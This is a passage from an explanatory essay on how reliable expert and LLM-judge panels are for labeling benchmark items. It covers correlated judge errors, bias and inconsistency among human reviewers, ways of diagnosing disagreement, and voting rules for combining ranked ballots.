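| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than that of the simulated independent panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The panel beat its average member, which was right about 67.5% of the time, but barely beat its best member. Identifying the best judge requires an answer key, so a test maker without a key couldn't just use that judge instead.

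Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel, even when they could use some of the correct answers to set the judges' weights.

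Ambiguous items explain only a little of the correlation between judges. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective size was still only 2.7. Some of the shared errors may not be errors, though. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the "correct" answer, so the models may have agreed on a reasonable alternative.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested a much larger panel on the same three language tasks. By the same measure, its 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. A different panel of 32 judged 1,000 online comments for toxicity, which is closer to a value judgment, and was worth 1.7 votes.

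Li and colleagues also show that the panel's effective size depends on what the votes are for. On the language tasks, the 32 judges reproduce the split in human opinion on an item as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human votes do. They match 4.2 to 6.5 human votes if the aim is only to have judges that deviate from human opinion in varied ways. Varied deviations don't guarantee accuracy, though, so the larger figures are no reason to trust the panel's labels more.

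### Judges that vote as a bloc

An average correlation can hide groups of judges who vote alike. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four AI judges, all OpenAI models, to find the first mistake in each of 57 records of a coding agent at work, ten of which were successful runs. The two newer judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave the same answer on 52 records. The two older ones, GPT-5.5 and o3, agreed on 21, and each pairing of a newer and an older judge agreed on between 9 and 16. Shen and colleagues conclude that the four judges form two lineages with different biases. The newer pair placed mistakes earlier and reported one in eight of the ten successful runs, while the older pair more often answered that there was no mistake.

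A model's name didn't reliably indicate its group. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that Shen and colleagues ran for contrast, agreed with GPT-5.5 on 24 records and with GPT-6.1 Sol on only 14. The models in the older group also agreed only loosely with each other. When asked three times, GPT-5.5 gave identical answers on only 6 of 20 records and o3 on only 5, so some of their disagreement was noise.

If a test maker took the most common of the four answers as the label, the two newer judges would usually decide it, because they nearly always agree and the older two usually don't. The newer judges' agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from different points to see where its chance of success fell. At 30 of the 46 steps that each of the newer judges marked in failed runs, that chance didn't fall.

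Judges can also vote as a bloc when they favor answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers, and every family favored answers from its own members, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's composition from an even balance across the families altered 18.5% of the outcomes.

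### What carries over to human panels

Correlated votes also reduce the effective size of a human panel, but there is no reason to assume that nine human experts are also worth two independent votes. Kohli estimated that ten human answers on the three language tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16.

This comparison probably makes the humans look better than they are. The answer key is the majority vote of the same 100 people, so a mistake most of them shared would count as the correct answer. Kohli also drew the ten answers at random from each item's pool, as if the annotators were interchangeable, so the estimate can't include any extra correlation between colleagues or people with the same training. A panel that one company recruits from a single field could have a much higher correlation.

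Measuring it would be hard, because Kohli's estimate needed an answer key and became stable only with 200 to 300 items that every judge had answered. Without an answer key, test makers can see how often the experts agree, but not how much of that agreement comes from shared competence and how much from shared error.

### Making votes less correlated

Test makers can recruit experts who are likely to make different mistakes, even if some are slightly weaker. If three experts are each right 70% of the time but always vote alike, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Replacing two of them with independent experts who are right only 65% of the time raises the majority's accuracy to 74%. The computer simulation in *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* includes a related benefit, which is that jurors from different groups can bring different information, so that less of what the jury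 knows is repeated.

Li and colleagues found the same trade-off among AI judges. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. In every case they tried, some replacement made the errors more varied and raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. The gains are small and somewhat overstated, because they chose and scored the panels on the same items.

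It is hard to predict which panel members will make different mistakes. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective size fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Similarly, researchers from different countries may have learned the same methods from the same textbook, and colleagues in the same department may often disagree. Asking candidates about their methods and assumptions is probably more useful than checking that they have different employers.

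Collecting every expert's first vote before anyone sees the others' answers also helps, and it takes little effort. It prevents experts from copying a leader and preserves a record of the original disagreement, even if the panel discusses the item later. But it can't undo influences from before the vote, so experts who vote separately can still be misled by the same pilot study.

More varied evidence can help with such items. One reviewer might check the proposal's code while another looks into how similar projects turned out. In Dietrich and List's terms, this makes the shared pool of evidence less likely to mislead, which raises the limit on the panel's accuracy. But the label then reflects information that isn't in the proposal. If the AI model being tested sees only the proposal, it may lose points for lacking that information rather than for poor judgment.

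## Documented biases and inconsistency of expert judges

The examples so far used invented competence figures, and the best measurements of correlated errors came from AI judges. Researchers have also tested human experts directly by asking judges to score the same thing twice, sending the same papers to separate committees, and checking whether irrelevant factors, such as the order in which musicians play, affect judgments. The results are mostly discouraging. Pooling votes would solve some of the problems, but others need a better test design.

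### Wine judges and the same bottle

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges tasted 30 wines, with some samples poured in threes from the same bottle. Only about one judge in ten scored identical samples within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

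Long experience doesn't seem to make expert judges consistent. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a test that judges pass if they give similar scores to samples of the same wine. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had worked in the wine industry for a long time.

Pooling works well against this kind of inconsistency. If each judge's repeated scores for one wine have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of four independent judges' scores has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging four tastings by one judge could also reduce the variation, but the result would still reflect one person's taste. Test makers usually collect one vote per expert on each item, so they can't tell whether a lone dissenter holds an unusual opinion or would vote differently on another day.

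### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyzes the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment, which was larger and which the committees didn't know about.

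| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers only one committee accepted | 26% | 23% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In 2014, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review the same sample of submissions. The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, but most of these were papers they both rejected. About half of the list of accepted papers would have been different if the conference had used different reviewers. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 and got nearly the same results, even though the conference had grown more than fivefold.

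The committees agreed least on the best papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for a talk or special mention and the other picked 25, but only 3 were on both lists. Reviewers also had to flag papers that raised ethical concerns, which is closer to the value judgments that AI benchmarks test. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with 3 in common. The expected overlap by chance was less than one paper, so the flags weren't random, but a label based on either list would have been very unreliable.

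When two committees split on a paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked its senior reviewers why. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. From the comments, Beygelzimer and colleagues identified three kinds of split: noise on borderline papers, real disagreement about a paper's value, and cases where one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof.

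More votes would help with borderline papers but would not settle disputes about a paper's value. They could do harm when a paper has a hidden flaw. If one reviewer in five notices that a proof is incorrect, a majority vote will usually approve the paper, so it is better for that reviewer to tell the others.

#### How many reviewers it takes

Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general severity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing differences in severity, they concluded that about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

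If reviewers' personal opinions are independent, one can calculate how much pooling helps. Write r for the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same papers. The average scores of two groups of n reviewers should then have the correlation

Rₙ = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, and Rₙ is the reliability of the average. A high r is good here because r measures how closely reviewers' scores agree, whereas it was bad in the formula for effective panel size, where r measured how closely their errors agree.

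| Reliability of one reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Needed to reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 7 |

The variances from 2014 imply a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, between two reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the 0.55 they observed between the two committees. But the 0.55 is a correlation between averages of about three reviewers, and if two single reviewers correlate at 0.50, the formula above gives 0.75 for such averages. A correlation of 0.55 between averages implies only 0.29 between single reviewers, and the 2021 data give about 0.31. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper, and so agreed more with each other than with reviewers on the other committee.

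### Grant panels that talk themselves into agreement

The clearest evidence that expert judges are inconsistent comes from grant review. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four mock panels run under US National Institutes of Health (NIH) procedures. All four drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. Within a panel, three members scored each application in advance, and the panel then discussed the applications with the best scores.

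Krippendorff's alpha within a panel averaged 0.09 before the discussion, barely better than chance, and 0.55 afterwards among the assigned reviewers. Agreement between panels, however, fell from 0.23 to 0.10. On a scale where 10 is best and 90 is worst, one application received 20 from one panel and 50 from another, while a third panel had ranked it too low to discuss.

In one recorded panel, three reviewers had each given an application a 4, on a scale where lower is better. The chair remarked that a 4 was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed their scores to 5. Each panel had worked out its own idea of what the numbers meant, and the reviewers on another panel gave the same application a 3.

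Pier and colleagues had expected discussion to bring the panels closer together. They mention an earlier Finnish experiment with two panels and 65 applications, in which discussion also failed to make scores more reliable. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 in the first reviews to 0.586 in the final ones. High agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that another panel would produce the same labels.

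Pier, Brauer and colleagues concluded in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) that an application's fate seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. Hamilton reported in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) that each reviewer was consistent, but the reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score.

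Pooling reduces such differences in severity, but with three reviewers per application, some applications will still get three harsh reviewers by chance. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a statistical model of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias influenced as many as a quarter of funding decisions. Asking experts to compare two proposals avoids much of the problem, because a harsh reviewer is harsh to both. Test makers who prefer scores can estimate each expert's severity and correct for it.

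#### Why the numbers look so bad

These experiments probably make grant review look worse than it is. NIH had funded 16 of the 25 applications as submitted and the other nine after revision, so the pool had no really bad ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. If true quality and personal opinion both have a variance of 1, the reliability of one score is 0.5. If the pool contains only good applications and the variance of quality falls to 0.1, reliability falls to 0.09, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Reliability estimates for NIH applications of all qualities are above 0.6.

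Reviewers can appear to agree more than they do. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships and grants, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets between 85 and 95 out of 100, reviewers will give similar scores without necessarily agreeing on which proposal is better. Similar scores are therefore not enough for a benchmark built from pairs of proposals, which needs reviewers to agree on the better one in each pair.

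Reviewers agree more often about weak grant applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable 81% to 82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% for the top ones. Part of this gap must be due to chance, because most applications fall below the funding line and two reviewers will often both say "no" anyway. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less.

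*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Specialists picked for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although the researchers had predicted they would disagree less. Reviewers assigned to study the application in depth disagreed about 6% less, and the reviewers' gender and age made very little difference.

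The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders, and the reliability of the average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Three of the funders would need 8, 9 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies that also found low reliability among journal reviewers, with an average reliability of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17. Benchmark panels commonly use three to five votes per item, which would probably not give very reliable labels in any of these settings.

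#### Whether the scores predict anything

Reliable scores can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They counted citations seven years later to see whether the 2014 reviewers had chosen well. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting weak papers but had struggled to identify strong ones.

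Studies of NIH grants fit the same pattern, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality because fashionable papers also get cited. *Does peer review choose the best science?* used grants from 1980 to 2008 and found that a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents, after controlling for the researchers' track records. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* re-examined such grants, focusing on those with the best scores, and found that the scores predicted little. These results can both be right if reviewers can tell weak work from strong work but not strong work from the strongest. If so, an answer key made from expert votes should be much more trustworthy for pairs that differ greatly in quality than for close ones.

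### Biases that a bigger panel would keep

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels is a demanding contest for pianists and violinists. Its twelve finalists play over six evenings in an order drawn by lot, so later players should be no better on average than earlier ones. The economists Herbert Glejser and Bruno Heyndels nevertheless found that musicians who played later tended to rank higher. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours confirmed in eleven piano contests that the order and timing of a performance helped to predict the result. They also found that a high rank improved a pianist's later career, so a lucky draw could have lasting benefits.

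A bigger jury would not reduce the order effect, because all the jurors hear the musicians in the same order. The effect may arise because the finalists all play the same newly written piece, which probably sounds less strange by the end of the week. A benchmark can avoid the problem more easily than a concert can, by showing each expert the items in a different random order. An item that comes late for one expert then comes early for another, so the order effect becomes noise, which shrinks when the votes are pooled. For pairs, half of the experts can see proposal A first and the other half can see proposal B first.

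#### Favoring one's own side

The economist Eric Zitzewitz found that Olympic judges in figure skating and ski jumping gave higher scores to athletes from their own countries than the other judges did. Averaging the panel's scores dilutes this favoritism. If one of nine judges adds 0.9 points for a compatriot, the average rises by only 0.1. If four allied judges each add 0.9 points, it rises by 0.4, so averaging helps less when other judges go along with the favoritism.

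Zitzewitz found that ski jumping judges tended to compensate for a biased colleague by scoring the favored athlete lower, while figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and judge as blocs. Ski jumping chose its Olympic judges centrally, and biased judges were less likely to be selected. In figure skating, national federations made the choice and were more likely to select biased judges. A benchmark whose experts come from rival schools of thought might show either pattern, depending on who selects them.

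The Eurovision Song Contest is the best-known case of suspected bloc voting. Each country has a jury of five music professionals, who can't vote for their own country and have no explicit criteria for choosing a winner (Burgoyne, Spijkervet and Baker, *Measuring the Eurovision Song Contest*). Researchers have suggested that geography and politics affect the votes. In 2022 the organizers replaced the votes of six national juries after finding irregular patterns in a semi-final.

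Neighboring countries can favor each other without agreeing to trade votes. Ginsburgh and Abdul Noury tested for vote trading in Eurovision and concluded that the quality of the acts and closeness in language and culture explained the votes better. A country with many culturally similar neighbors gains whether the cause is a deal or shared taste, and adding more juries from the same region would increase its advantage. Inviting equal numbers of juries from each region would reduce that advantage, but someone would first have to define the regions.

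Experts can still be better than the public at ignoring irrelevant influences. Marco Haan and two colleagues compared national Eurovision finals judged by experts with finals judged by the public. Factors unrelated to quality, such as the order of appearance, affected the experts' results less. So experts' votes may be worth paying for despite their biases, because the realistic alternative is often worse.

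### Moral philosophers

Moral philosophers should be experts on which of two acts is worse, if anyone is. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. In one version, they turn the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person, and in another they push someone into its path. People who read about the pushing first tend to judge the turning more harshly.

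In a 2012 study, the order in which moral scenarios were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and the general public. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested framing, for example by describing the same outcome as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were again as susceptible as other academics. Making them wait and consider other ways of describing the case didn't help, and self-described experts on the specific issue did no better.

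Later work by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann is slightly more favorable to philosophers. They tested five well-known biases on expert ethicists and laypeople. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases a little less than they affected laypeople.

Varying the order and wording between experts would turn most of these effects into noise, as with the musicians, whereas a bigger panel would not remove them. The fix is less satisfying here because, if 70% of ethicists condemn an act under one description and 40% under another, the 55% average is only a compromise between the two. It would be more honest to mark the item as sensitive to wording or drop it from the test.

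These experiments measured the ability that a benchmark relies on when it asks for quick verdicts on short cases. Ethicists may still be better than other people at constructing arguments or noticing a contradiction, which the experiments didn't test.

### Experts who grade AI output

Experts who label AI output disagree at least as much as reviewers do. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts in language technology and IT who scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their minds. No score moved by more than a point, which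 is somewhat reassuring.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert. Adding the written criteria to the expert's background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. Perhaps the experts' real standards are partly tacit, or the experts made up tidier reasons afterwards. The model may also have been too small and old to make good use of the criteria.

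The model did worst on innovativeness, the need for the product and competitive advantage, where it matched the experts' exact scores less than 10% of the time. It matched them 33% to 36% of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity. Lin and colleagues think the harder qualities depend more on outside knowledge and on what the expert values. That seems plausible, although market size also requires outside knowledge and was one of the easier ones.

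Experts can disagree even on factual questions. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to write weather reports and needed to know whether the claims in one report matched another report. Three meteorologists received the same definitions and labeled the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral. The three pairs of meteorologists agreed on 46, 48 and 57 claims, with kappas between 0.21 and 0.31.

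In each pair of meteorologists, one chose "supported" and the other "refuted" on only 10 to 14 claims. Most of their disagreements were about when to call a claim neutral. Suppose a report predicts heavy snow in the northern Rockies, and the claim is that Montana will have travel problems. Two careful readers could be right about the weather and still disagree, because one calls the claim supported on the grounds that heavy snow blocks roads, and the other calls it neutral because the report doesn't mention travel.

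A majority vote of three does little to settle the label for such a claim. When the meteorologists gave three different answers, Yu and colleagues labeled the claim neutral, which was a sensible convention but not evidence that the claim was neutral. A sentence in the instructions about implied consequences would probably help more than extra votes.

### Error, vague criteria or different values

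*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) argues that low agreement among grant reviewers mainly reflects the many aspects of a proposal they must weigh, rather than incompetence. Hesselberg and colleagues likewise attribute most disagreement to ambiguity in the application and ordinary variability in human judgment, since stable habits of individual reviewers explained only about 3% of it. But the agreement rate alone can't show why two experts disagree. One may have been careless or missed a fact, or they may have understood the question differently or want different things.

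Asking experts to judge some items again a few weeks later helps to separate carelessness from the rest. Suppose experts choose between two proposals, match their own earlier choice 80% of the time, and match each other's choices 70% of the time. If they all had the same underlying opinions and differed only through random slips, they would match each other 80% of the time too. The gap of 10 points must come from stable differences. If slips are equally common on all items, two experts with the same underlying opinion on an item agree 80% of the time, and two with opposite opinions agree 20% of the time. Writing d for the share of items on which their opinions are opposite gives

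0.8 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × d = 0.7

so d is about 0.17. These experts really disagree on one item in six, and most of the rest of their disagreement is noise. The repeated items should look unfamiliar, because an expert who remembers the first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

Other steps can separate the stable differences from one another:

| Cause of disagreement | Judging the item again | Learning a fact that a colleague noticed | Clearer instructions |
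|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes | Little effect | Little effect |
| A missed fact | The answer stays the same | The experts come to agree | Little effect |
| Vague criteria | The answer stays the same | Little effect | The experts agree and accept the instructions |
| Different values | The answer stays the same | Little effect | The experts dispute the instructions, or agree only by setting their own view aside |

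Detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but people can follow a rule they think is wrong. Test makers should therefore also ask the experts whether the instructions match their own idea of a good answer.

Scoring the parts of a judgment separately also helps. Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores for clarity, rigor, significance and originality, which the committee would then combine in an agreed way. Suppose two reviewers both give proposal A 9 for originality and 5 for rigor, and proposal B 5 for originality and 8 for rigor. If one reviewer puts 70% of the weight on originality and 30% on rigor, A gets 7.8 and B gets 5.9. If the other reverses those weights, A gets 6.2 and B gets 7.1. The reviewers disagree only about which criterion matters more, which an overall vote would have hidden. If their scores for rigor had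 differed instead, it would make sense to look first for a missed fact or a vague definition.

A test maker can check for these problems with a small experiment. With 200 items, they could repeat 40, ask for separate scores on another 40, and have experts explain their votes on the items where they still disagree. Collecting more votes addresses carelessness, sharing evidence addresses missed facts, and rewriting the question addresses vague criteria. If the experts want different things, the test maker has to either decide whose values the label should represent or record the disagreement.

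## Turning ranked ballots into one ranking

When experts choose between two options, a simple majority is the obvious way to combine their votes. With three or more options, test makers often ask each expert to rank them all, and many rules for combining the rankings are reasonable. Different rules can produce different labels from the same ballots, so the choice of rule can determine whether a model's answer counts as right.

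Suppose five experts rank three research proposals from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

Pairwise majority treats each pair of proposals as a separate contest. A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0, so the ranking is A, B, C.

The Borda rule, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda presented in 1770, gives each proposal points for its position on each ballot. With three proposals, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2, so the ranking is B, A, C.

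The Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. Each ballot orders three pairs, so five ballots contain 15 pairwise votes. The ranking A, B, C matches 11 of them (3 for A over B, 3 for A over C and 5 for B over C) and contradicts the other 4.

| Possible ranking | Votes it matches | Votes it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 11 | 4 |
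| B, A, C | 10 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 11 |

On a benchmark question about whether A or B is better, a model that answers A is right under pairwise majority and Kemeny but wrong under Borda.

Both labels are defensible. B looks like a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while two experts rank A last. But B wins under Borda only because C is on the list; without C, A would beat B by 3 points to 2. Every expert ranks C below B, so it is odd that including C changes whether B ranks above A.

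Condorcet attacked Borda's rule for this reason. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives an example with 100 voters in which adding three weak options reverses the Borda order of the three strong ones but leaves their Kemeny order unchanged. A defender of Borda could reply that two experts placed C between B and A, which suggests that they think A is much worse than B. That may be so, but the strength of this evidence depends on which other proposals the test maker happened to include.

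### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority has a different problem, which is that it doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three experts rank the proposals A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. Borda gives every proposal 3 points and Kemeny leaves three rankings tied, so neither method settles the order. If a benchmark used the three majorities as labels, a model with a consistent ranking could match at most two of them.

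The Kemeny rule can resolve a cycle when the majorities differ in size. In one of Condorcet's examples, 33 of 60 voters prefer *a* to *b*, 42 prefer *b* to *c*, and 35 prefer *c* to *a*. Kemeny reverses the narrowest majority and ranks the options *b*, *c*, *a*. Borda ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. The two rules therefore give opposite labels for *a* and *c*, and both rank *b* above *a*, against the majority.

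The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings has some such defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that one might want a rule to meet:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any combination of individual rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
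| Weak Pareto | If every expert ranks one option above another, so does the result |
| Nondictatorship | There is no expert whose strict preferences the result always follows |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two options in the result depends only on how the experts order those two |

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority fails social ordering because it can produce cycles. Borda and Kemeny fail independence. In the 60-voter example, Kemeny ranks *b* above *a*, but it would rank *a* above *b* if *c* dropped out.

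Young argues that Kemeny's failure is milder. Options next to each other in a Kemeny ranking keep their order when the others are removed, so removing options from the bottom never changes the order of the options above them. According to Young, Kemeny is the only rule that has this property and meets four standard conditions, such as treating all voters alike.

Test makers can sometimes avoid the theorem. It doesn't apply to a benchmark of unrelated pairs, because each question has only two options. Pairwise majority also produces no cycles if the options lie on a single scale, say from cautious to bold, and each expert prefers options closer to their own ideal point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes grading as another way to avoid the theorem, since Arrow considered only rankings. But experts may mean different things by the same grade, as the grant reviewers' scores showed.

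### Ballots as noisy readings of a true ranking

On the truth reading of a label, one can ask which rule is most likely to recover the correct ranking. Condorcet assumed that an expert orders each pair of options correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and independently of the other pairs and the other experts. If a possible ranking matches s of the M pairwise votes, the probability of seeing those votes when that ranking is the true one is proportional to

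pˢ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ˢ

The ballots are most likely if the true ranking is the one that matches the most votes, which is the Kemeny ranking. In the five-expert example, A, B, C matches 11 votes and B, A, C matches 10, so the ballots are p/(1 − p) times as likely if the true ranking is A, B, C as they are if it is B, A, C. With p = 0.6, this ratio is only 1.5.

The most likely ranking doesn't always start with the option that is most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that Borda sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option. In the five-ballot example, the most likely ranking puts A first and matches 11 votes, but the other ranking with A first matches only 6. The two rankings with B first match 10 and 9. If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote and p is 0.55, B has a 44% chance of being the best proposal and A has 40%. If p is 0.7,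 A has 62% and B has 37%. A overtakes B at a p of about 0.59. So even with an agreed theory of how experts make mistakes, the label can depend on how competent they are and whether the test maker wants the best proposal or the best ranking.

Under other noise models, other rules give the most likely answer. Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common rules do this for at least one noise model, assuming the experts vote independently and are equally reliable.

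| Rule | How it orders the options | Fits a noise model for the winner | Fits one for the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda and other scoring rules | By points for position | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | By repeatedly removing the option with the fewest first places | No | Yes |
| Copeland | By pairwise contests won minus contests lost | No | No |
| Maximin | By votes received in the worst pairwise contest | No | No |
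| Bucklin | By how far down the ballots one must read before more than half list the option | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | By accepting pairwise results from the most votes down and skipping contradictions | No | No |

Under one noise model that suits Borda with three options, each expert ranks the best option first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. The five ballots are then twice as likely if B is the best proposal as if A is. Someone who prefers Kemeny's label to Borda's could therefore have a different view of how experts make mistakes, which is partly an empirical question.

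To show that no noise model fits a voting rule, Conitzer and Sandholm looked for two groups of voters who choose the same winner separately but a different one together. Suppose 13 experts use the single transferable vote. Six rank the options *b*, *a*, *c*, four rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and three rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Option *c* is eliminated first, its three votes move to *a*, and *a* wins by 7 to 6. Another 13 experts vote the same way with *b* and *c* swapped, so *a* wins again. But when the two groups vote together, *b* and *c* have nine first places each and *a* has eight, so *a* is eliminated first. This can't happen with a rule that always finds the most likely winner, because if *a* is the most likely winner given each group's independent votes, it is also the most likely given both.

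A voting rule can easily fit some noise model, because the model needn't be realistic. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that every rule fits such a model if the experts' votes can depend on each other, as they often do on real panels.

The Kemeny rule also makes sense if ballots express preferences. It picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options they order differently. Young therefore describes this ranking as a kind of median. Minimizing the sum of the squared distances would instead give a mean, which extreme ballots can distort. In Young's example, 21 of 41 voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, but the mean ranking is *b*, *a*, *c*.

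### Three ranking models

Researchers often fit a statistical model to the votes rather than apply a voting rule. The choice of model also affects the labels.

The Mallows model assumes a central ranking π and makes a ballot less likely the further it is from π:

P(ballot r) ∝ φᵈ

Here d is the number of pairs that r and π order differently, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the ballots vary. With three options and φ = 0.5, an expert gives the central ranking 38% of the time and its reverse 5%. The best-fitting central ranking is the Kemeny ranking.

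The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a quality score θᵢ, and only the difference between two scores matters:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to whole rankings. An expert picks a favorite with probability proportional to e^θ, then picks the best of the remaining options in the same way, and so on. For three options,

P(A, B, C) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB + e^θC) × e^θB / (e^θB + e^θC)

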